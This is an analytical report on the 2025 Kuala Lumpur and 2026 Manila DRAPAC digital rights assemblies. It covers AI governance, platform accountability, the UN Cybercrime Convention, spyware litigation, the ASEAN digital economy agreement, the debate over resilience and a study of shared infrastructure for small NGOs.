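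The programme had three tracks. "Shaping power, driving change" covered work on governments, companies and international bodies; "Strengthening movements, securing our future" covered the safety and survival of organisations; and "Beyond boundaries, beyond limits" was for unfamiliar allies and ideas. EngageMedia put the full programme behind a sign-in, so outsiders cannot count its subjects as they could for Taipei.

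AI had become a bigger topic. A participant who had attended all three assemblies wrote in Foundation for Media Alternatives' *Three Years at DRAPAC* that much of the dialogue in Kuala Lumpur was about regulating and rethinking AI. APC listed 20 sessions involving its network, excluding plenaries. Five had AI in their titles, compared with three on AI or deepfakes among Taipei's 34. The difference is large enough to support the participant's impression, although APC's list is not a random sample of the programme.

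Much of this was about who gets to make AI policy. EngageMedia led a panel on what keeps civil society out of public consultations. It also joined CIJ, Oxfam and the Wikimedia Foundation in convening an invitation-only discussion with government, industry and academics. The aim was for Malaysia's AI policy to uphold human rights as well as promote growth, according to Sinar Project's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion for the Development of Public Interest AI Governance*. Thai Netizen Network spoke at a session on a template for reporting harm caused by AI.

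The Digital Empowerment Foundation (2025), an Indian group, singled out a "datawalking" workshop on surveillance, in which participants mapped the cameras, Wi-Fi networks and devices that track people in everyday places and asked whose safety the monitoring serves and whose access it restricts. A fellow from Vietnam Rise, writing in EngageMedia's *Dispatches from DRAPAC25* (2025), described INITIATE.MY's panel on abuse through technology. The panel found that Myanmar, the Philippines and Indonesia had all introduced laws requiring people to show identification to register devices, SIM cards or social media accounts.

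Age checks on websites raise a related problem, because keeping children out usually means collecting data from adults as well. Open Net's *DRAPAC 2025 Kuala Lumpr* (2025) describes a workshop on this where Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN special rapporteur on privacy, argued that any age check has to be necessary and proportionate in what data it collects, how long it stores the data, and for what purpose. Speakers from Manushya Foundation went further, arguing that laws requiring these checks protect an idea of childhood innocence available only to affluent families. Someone in the audience asked what the state should do for children whose parents work too much to supervise them. The moderator, K.S. Park of Open Net, replied that the state has a role but that these laws are written as if it could do everything. His point about overreach is fair but offers those parents little help. The organisers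 were working towards a "Kuala Lumpur Statement", but Open Net's account mentions only a draft and a separate statement by Manushya.

### Platforms

CIJ, Sinar Project and ARTICLE 19 ran the main session on platform accountability, "Scroll, Post, Delete… But Who's Responsible?", for more than 40 participants. Malaysia was introducing licences for social media companies. The organisers feared that a vague definition of "harmful" content would lead to censorship, but they also thought that the platforms were failing to regulate themselves. *Scroll, Post, Delete… But Who's Responsible?*, by the Sinar Project contributor massibelaid (2025), lists the foreign models that the organisers planned to compare: a voluntary council in Ireland, a code of practice in New Zealand, and the British regulator Ofcom.

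The letter to UNESCO after Chiang Mai had set out what civil society did not want, and here the organisers were trying to design an alternative. The next day CIJ held a closed-door workshop that included platform representatives. A closed meeting lets company staff speak more freely, but outsiders cannot check what the companies agreed to, if anything.

The follow-up to this part of DRAPAC25 is the best documented. A two-day workshop in the same building in December aimed to design a national accountability model, according to Sinar Project's *(Re)imagining a Multi-Stakeholder Model for Internet Safety in Malaysia* (2025). ARTICLE 19, CIJ and Sinar Project then responded jointly to a 2026 consultation on draft codes under Malaysia's new Online Safety Act, according to ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia*. They took the subject to Manila in June, and in July 2026 they were preparing a third gathering on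 the Malaysian model, according to Tan and Shaharuddin's *A Multistakeholder Co-regulatory Model for Digital Governance in ASEAN* (2026). Almost a year after the assembly, the model was still a plan. The cooperation was also not entirely a result of the assembly, since CIJ and Sinar Project were already working together.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The panel on the UN Convention against Cybercrime was at the same time as "Scroll, Post, Delete", so people interested in both policing and platforms had to choose. The UN General Assembly had adopted the treaty in December 2024, and states were due to sign it in Hanoi two months after DRAPAC25. Access Now hosted the panel, with speakers from ARTICLE 19 and the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), which promotes human rights through law.

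The day before the assembly, the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ) and Access Now hosted a workshop for 30 NGO representatives, where they went through the treaty. The ICJ's *human rights defenders consider how to address new UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025) lists three objections. The first is that the treaty's scope and definitions are so vague that governments could use it to criminalise online criticism. The second is that it leaves safeguards, such as requiring a judge's authorisation, to each country's own law. The third is that it provides for broad cooperation between police forces without spelling out the limits that human rights law requires. The last two problems are worse together, because a state with strong safeguards may have to deal with requests from one with hardly any.

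The signing of the UN Convention against Cybercrime went ahead in Hanoi with 72 states, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists seven ASEAN members among the signatories, including Malaysia, in *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, but by September 2026 only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified the convention.

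The panel had also discussed how civil society could take part in implementing the treaty. That was still in dispute in November 2026. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that states failed in January to agree on rules for non-governmental participation, and that some proposals would restrict references to conditions in particular countries. A group that could not name a country would find it very hard to present evidence of abuse.

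### Security, money and new allies

Digital security support was the most practical part of the second track. EngageMedia and its partners offered 30-minute consultations to human rights defenders with a technical problem. Access Now's helpline and the Digital Defenders Partnership hosted a meeting for people who provide such support, and another session covered feminist helplines for survivors of online abuse. At the Open Tech Camp, participants discussed the forensic tools that governments use to extract data from seized devices. They complained that NGOs have few IT staff and get short, one-off trainings. They wanted to pool technical and legal help across the region.

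A group of organisations and IT experts officially launched the Digital Justice Network at the camp, following earlier plans for a regional support network. The Vietnam Rise fellow, whose organisation was developing a helpdesk, was among those invited to join.

The other concern was funding, and Architects of Diversity co-led a workshop on "alternative economic models" for groups that were losing foreign aid. The Digital Empowerment Foundation left with a list of options that included social enterprises, mutual aid, shared infrastructure and joint fundraising.

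The third track brought in environmental campaigners, labour organisers and healthcare workers. One session covered geospatial AI, also discussed in Taipei, and how Indigenous peoples could control the data. The camp also had discussions on technology for gibbon conservation and on satellite internet. In the satellite discussion, participants examined the claim that satellites reliably get round internet shutdowns, and concluded that simple versions of it leave out the cost, the regulations and the risk of surveillance.

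### Story cards and a map

To try to measure what people got from the assembly, EngageMedia handed out "story cards" during and after the parallel sessions, and 117 participants filled them in anonymously. Nearly 80% reported new perspectives or a deeper understanding of digital rights, 45% reported new connections or emerging collaborations, and over 60% planned to share or apply what they had learned. Unlike the Taipei survey results, these include the number of respondents.

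In a footnote, EngageMedia warns against generalising from the cards because they came from a small convenience sample of whoever was available and willing. How the sample was chosen matters much more than its size. If EngageMedia had picked 117 of the 531 participants at random, the 45% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is good enough for this purpose. But the respondents selected themselves, which raises the same doubt as the Taipei survey did.

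About 53 people, or 10% of those who attended, reported a new connection or an emerging collaboration on their cards. The true share could be anywhere from 10% to 88%, because some or all of the people who didn't fill in a card may also have made a connection. The category also combines swapping phone numbers with starting a joint project, and because the cards were anonymous, nobody can ask the respondents which they meant.

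The second measure was a "connections map", which EngageMedia displayed at the end of the second day. It showed nearly 100 new connections across more than 130 organisations from almost 25 countries. EngageMedia took this as a sign of rapid expansion, but there was no earlier map to compare it with.

If each of the 100 new connections joins two organisations, the 130 organisations on the map made an average of about one and a half each. Linking all 130 takes at least 129 connections, so the new ones alone would leave at least 30 separate clusters. Older ties may well join many of these clusters, but the count excludes those ties. It also cannot show whether a connection lasted or whether the two organisations would have met anyway.

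Naming organisations gives the map a big advantage over the cards. Digizen, a fellow organisation from South Asia, had begun a partnership with Digisec Lab on media literacy and digital security. Fellows from Thibi, which investigates and visualises data, were exploring collaborations with at least four others. Asking these groups a year later what they had done together would be a better test than either of EngageMedia's totals.

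Despite the "Pacific" in DRAPAC's name, the map showed only one member from the Pacific Islands after three assemblies. EngageMedia listed that member, NetMission.Asia, under Papua New Guinea and called it the first from that part of the region.

### Country nodes and shared infrastructure

Towards the end, the organisers and participants discussed what DRAPAC was for. According to EngageMedia's summary, it had become "shared infrastructure" for the region's digital rights movement. This meant helping advocates find each other and reach decision-makers, and producing resources they could own together, such as advocacy tools, regional indices, and guidance for defenders at risk.

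Participants also proposed DRAPAC nodes in individual countries and smaller communities that grassroots groups could join more easily. They offered to share research, host local meetups and mentor younger advocates. The proposal resembles the permanent network that EngageMedia had tried to launch in Chiang Mai, but it would start from national groups. EngageMedia did not say who would pay for a node or decide what it did. INITIATE.MY's point about funding co-hosts applies here too, because volunteers can host a meetup but would find it hard to run a year-round organisation in their spare time.

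## Manila, June 2026: shared resources, AI and the dispute over resilience

The fourth assembly, DRAPAC26, met in Manila from 8 to 10 June 2026. As in Kuala Lumpur, EngageMedia worked with co-hosts, this time two Philippine organisations, the Foundation for Media Alternatives and DAKILA. The Foundation had helped to steer the first assembly. Artists and activists founded DAKILA in 2005 to campaign for human rights through art and popular culture.

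The organisers received over 450 proposals for about 60 sessions and exhibits, according to EngageMedia's *The DRAPAC26 programme is now live!*. That is roughly one place for every seven or eight proposals, compared with one for every four or five in Taipei. In *Mabuhay! The DRAPAC Assembly is coming to Manila in June 2026*, Pacia (2025) had told applicants that the organisers wanted sessions on shared resources that drew on experience from more than one country and included speakers from underrepresented communities.

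Sources disagree on how many people attended. EngageMedia's introduction to Jacob's speech, *Calling for “a resistant digital future” at DRAPAC26*, gives a figure of over 600, as does Newsbytes.PH's *Digital rights advocates gather in PH* (2026). Rahman's *Respect strength, question power*, written for the development organisation Hivos, gives more than 800. Nobody has explained either count. Remote participants might account for the difference, since 200 people registered to follow the Kuala Lumpur assembly online, but that is a guess. Even the lower figure would make Manila the largest of the four assemblies.

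The first two days had two tracks. "Co-creating shared resources" covered platforms, databases, skills and networks that groups could use together, and "Collaborative action across movements" covered working with governments and companies on digital policy. The third day was for workshops on shared tools. EngageMedia also ran a "peer lab" for digital security in Myanmar, where anyone with a prototype, research project or community programme could get a quick review and perhaps resources, according to EngageMedia's *Meet the people behind the ‘bayanihan’ spirit* (2026).

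By early December 2026, EngageMedia's blog had no public report on DRAPAC26 like those for Taipei and Kuala Lumpur, and the complete programme was behind a login. The main evidence of what happened at the meeting is therefore participants' later accounts, which focus on the sessions that interested them.

### Funding cuts and the loss of RightsCon

A week before the opening, Phet Sayo wrote in EngageMedia's *DRAPAC26* (2026) that "the financing of the civic tech ecosystem is in crisis" and that rising authoritarianism was making the same work more dangerous. Civic tech is technology for public participation and the defence of rights. *Shared Infrastructure for Civil Society Sustainability* (Prakkash, 2026), a study that EngageMedia commissioned, describes a Malaysian organisation that had the money to hire an agency for a campaign, then lost it after political changes overseas. The campaign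 stalled before the organisation's own staff could take over the work.

The field had also just lost its largest meeting, Access Now's RightsCon. It was due to open in Lusaka, Zambia, on 5 May, with more than 2,600 people attending in person and 1,100 online. On 28 April state-owned media announced that the government had "postponed" it. Delegates were already on their way, according to *Censored in Lusaka* (Heard, 2026).

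Zambia's technology ministry wrote that it needed fuller disclosure of the topics to ensure they fitted the country's "national values". Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) gives another reason. The ministry had telephoned on 27 April to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese participants were coming. Access Now then heard from several informal sources that the conference could go ahead if it moderated certain topics and excluded some communities, including the Taiwanese. Access Now refused and cancelled the whole event, including the online sessions.

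The part about China is based on Access Now's account of private conversations, but the ministry's letter confirms that the government objected to something in the programme. The case is a warning for anyone choosing a host country, because Access Now had signed a memorandum with the ministry and the government had endorsed the conference in a press release the day before the telephone call.

### Spyware and the cost of proving it

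Hyra Basit, a fellow from Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, gives the fullest account of the surveillance sessions in *Battles of Imagination*. Basit reports that much of the spyware in South and Southeast Asia comes from Israel and that its users adapt it locally. In India and Bangladesh, service delivery apps have become a way to spread surveillance tools. When victims go to court, judges often stall, approve the surveillance or find a "lack of evidence".

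The hopeful case was Thailand, where Basit credits a year of litigation with identifying 35 human rights defenders and academics targeted with NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. NSO hired leading Thai lawyers, and Basit counts it as progress that the company had to appear at all. This was a modest victory, far short of compensation or an end to the spying.

Participants wanted cheap forensic tools because courts demand evidence, and people who can't afford to have a phone examined have little to show a judge. The need may grow. Participants heard that hackers for hire are now cheaper than commercial spyware and harder to trace, and that attackers may start using AI both to break in and to delete the evidence. A tool that finds today's spyware could find nothing after such an attack, so somebody would have to keep updating it. Basit does not name an organisation that offered to build or maintain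 such a tool.

EngageMedia and EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, listed internet shutdowns among the assembly's subjects. None of the participants' accounts cited here describes a session on shutdowns, so it is hard to say whether the discussion had progressed since Chiang Mai.

### Social media bans, manipulative design and content moderation

The Kuala Lumpur meeting had discussed age checks, and participants in Manila discussed the broader question of whether to ban children from social media. According to Basit, they overwhelmingly thought that sweeping bans backfire, because bans cut girls off from supportive networks, young people move to gaming platforms anyway, and parents get a false sense of security. Participants preferred digital literacy teaching throughout childhood to the usual one-off presentation. Some young people already compile their own lists of coded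 words and emojis to stay safe.

These are the views of digital rights advocates, and Basit gives no data from a country that has tried a ban. The objections also partly conflict. If most teenagers go elsewhere, a ban isolates girls less than its critics fear, although the places they go may be worse.

A session called "Algorithm Anonymous" was about how platforms hold people's attention. Rahman describes a discussion of deceptive design, the tricks websites use to get people to buy something, share more data or sign up for a service when they hadn't planned to. Participants then looked at how social media, fitness and health apps keep people coming back for approval. Rules against such designs might protect children better than a ban. They would cover adults too, so nobody would have to prove their age.

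The Southeast Asian Collaborative Policy Network, one of UNESCO's critics in 2023, hosted a session on how civil society deals with the companies over content moderation. In Manushya Foundation's *Manushya at #DRAPAC2026*, director Emilie Palamy Pradichit argues that moderation helps states pursue activists who have fled abroad. Pradichit also objected to companies treating the return of a deleted post as a remedy. By then the harm has happened, and a restored post about last week's protest is of little use to the activist who wrote it.

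### Who shapes AI

AI had been a minor subject in Chiang Mai, but Rahman writes that "countless sessions" dealt with it in Manila. The sessions Rahman found most interesting treated AI as a political matter. A chatbot's answers depend on the user's question, but also on company instructions that the user never sees, on the training data, and on commercial and political decisions about both. Rahman applies the programmers' rule "garbage in, garbage out" to chatbots and adds that somebody decides whose knowledge goes in.

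A first-time participant makes a similar point in *Making Visible the Invisible*, written for the documentary film organisation In-Docs. People often hear that they must adopt AI or be left behind, the participant writes, but a debate only about how to adapt never gets to who designed the technology and for whom. Re:Gain's workshop, "Generating Lexicon of AI", took up this problem by asking how the words people use for AI shape what they understand by it and what they think to question.

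In another workshop, the writer's group considered a hospital that wants to introduce AI. The group easily came up with management's arguments for it, which were efficiency, lower costs and accuracy. It then asked what happens to confidentiality once patients' records enter a networked AI system, and noted that confidentiality was already fragile with manual procedures. The writer concludes that AI mostly reproduces existing problems in a new form.

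I think that is only partly true of hospitals. A network breach can expose every patient's files at once, far more than a careless clerk could expose from one cabinet. The self-erasing attacks that worried people in the spyware sessions would also be hard to call an old problem.

### The ASEAN agreement

Sayo attributed the choice of Manila to the Philippines' long history of advocacy on technology and rights and to its turn as chair of ASEAN in 2026. The main grievance was the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which the member states had been negotiating since September 2023. Liza Garcia, executive director of the Foundation for Media Alternatives, told the assembly that the peoples of Southeast Asia were "left in the dark and excluded" from the drafting.

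DEFA is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, electronic payments, cross-border data flows, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It also covers digital identity and the protection of consumers from online scams (Nuval, 2026, *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*). Members that are ready can start a project, such as data transfers in one industry, and the others can join later.

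Much of this would be useful to a small business that sells abroad. But when a company moves personal data to another country, the people it describes may depend on that country's privacy law, and data protection varies widely among ASEAN's members. The Foundation for Media Alternatives held a session in Manila on these differences. A binding treaty is also harder to change than a national law, so it matters who sees the text before governments sign it.

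Digital rights, labour and consumer groups called for transparency and public engagement in a joint letter in October 2025 (Foundation for Media Alternatives, *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*, 2025). In February 2026 Access Now, EngageMedia, FORUM-ASIA, Oxfam and the Wikimedia Foundation published a paper on ASEAN's digital policies. The same five organisations had held the consultation on ASEAN in Kuala Lumpur. They found that ASEAN's documents stress economic efficiency and contain little on human rights (Nacional, *Civil society pushes for rights-based digital future in ASEAN*, 2026). They wanted consultation at every stage (Oxfam, *ASEAN in the Digital Age*). In April, trade unions objected to the closed negotiations (ITUC-Asia Pacific, *No to Secret Digital Trade Deals*, 2026).

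By the time Garcia spoke, it was probably too late to change the text. ASEAN (2026) announced on 30 May that senior officials had resolved all outstanding issues at a meeting in Manila, nine days before the assembly opened in the same city. EngageMedia held a closed side event on ASEAN's digital trade rules during the assembly.

Access does not seem to have improved since. *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (Liang, 2026) reports that in September these groups were still asking ASEAN to release the text and to strengthen safeguards for privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate. Ministers signed the agreement on 14 November, and the next day Daily Tribune's *DEFA* reported that labour groups had complained about the lack of transparency. The agreement takes effect 180 days after the signing, in mid-May 2027. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong,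 said that governments would need to engage the private sector, especially smaller firms, in putting it into practice. Cepeda's report of his remarks does not mention civil society.

### Resilience or resistance

When EngageMedia announced the Manila assembly in December 2025, its theme was "Building the Commons: Scaling Collective Resources for Our Digital Futures". By June the theme had become "Resilient Digital Futures: Co-creating Collective Resources Across Movements", and the addition of the word "resilient" started an argument.

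Jamael Jacob, legal and policy adviser to the Foundation for Media Alternatives, closed the second day with a speech against resilience. He said governments praise the resilience of the poor to distract from the corruption that keeps them poor, and companies praise resilient employees instead of making the work safer. Activists also praise their own resilience when they congratulate one another on enduring funding cuts and state harassment. Jacob argued that resilience helps people survive these conditions but leaves the causes in place.

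Jacob's main example was the 333 years of Spanish rule in the Philippines. Filipinos showed resilience by keeping parts of their older identity throughout, but according to Jacob, resistance ended Spanish rule, growing into refusal and then revolution.

This was a dispute inside the host group. Jacob, who works for a co-host, credited Sayo and another speaker with saying at the previous day's plenary that people abuse the idea of resilience to excuse negligence and avoid accountability. Jacob accepted all the practical plans made under the theme, from crowdsourcing to social enterprises, and wanted only to "adjust the aim".

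Rahman, who leads a Hivos programme in Indonesia, had a related doubt: admiring people for enduring can hide the systems that oppress them, and can celebrate the strong while those who struggle "are quietly left to fend for themselves". The second point is more practical because it affects who gets help. An assembly that chooses fellows and speakers for what they have withstood could easily overlook an activist who burned out.

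The organisers argued that groups should pool resources because none could cope with the crisis alone. They compared this to *bayanihan*, the Filipino custom in which neighbours carry a family's house to safer ground. Jacob would presumably ask why groups keep facing such crises. But a group needs staff and money to resist anything, and in Prakkash's study one organisation had to stop its work on legislative reform because it ran out of funds.

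### What small organisations could share

Prakkash, working with Sinar Project, conducted nine interviews at six organisations in and around Kuala Lumpur between April and June 2026. Most of the organisations had fewer than 20 staff, and several had five or fewer. EngageMedia published the results in July. The study tests the Manila assembly's theme better than anything said there, though it began before the assembly and did not result from it.

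Almost none of the organisations had their own specialist in IT, digital security or law. The work fell to whoever was most willing or most confident with computers. In one organisation, security depended on one person making changes by hand. Another kept unencrypted drives in a locked desk drawer. A director described losing sleep over the number of daily tasks. Donors and partners sometimes imposed their own software, which left files scattered and gave staff more accounts to secure.

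The groups already shared cameras, meeting rooms, legal advice and the names of trusted lawyers. Prakkash concludes that a lack of rules, rather than a lack of trust, stops them from sharing more. The rules would have to settle who controls a shared system, who pays for it, who is liable if it fails, and what happens when a member leaves. But one interviewee, who had to choose between trust, cost, governance and technical capacity, picked technical capacity. Staff wanted to do human rights work rather than learn to run servers.

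The finding about trust is also weaker than it looks. Prakkash warns that the organisations came from overlapping networks that already work together, so they may be more willing to share than most. EngageMedia and Sinar Project also have a stake in the idea of shared infrastructure.

Pooling has a danger of its own, because one break-in or police raid could expose everybody's data. Interviewees wanted encryption and separate partitions for each organisation, and one group thought a single shared server too risky to rely on. Prakkash therefore recommends starting with things that would do little damage if they went wrong:

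- Within six months, and with little or no extra money, groups could hold monthly meetings to learn from one another, share templates and security checklists, keep a list of trusted lawyers and security responders, and write down rules for lending equipment.
- They could then pool services, such as a technical administrator or legal adviser who works for several organisations. Prakkash sees this as the strongest opportunity, since groups lack people to maintain tools more than they lack tools.
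- Shared hosting, backups and funds should come last, once the rules, skills and money are in place.

The first step is cheap enough to try almost anywhere. The second is harder to fund because most of the interviewed organisations depend on project grants, which pay to build a system but seldom to keep it running. The same problem made pooling attractive in the first place. Sharing an administrator between six groups cuts the cost to each, but someone still has to pay the salary after the grant ends.
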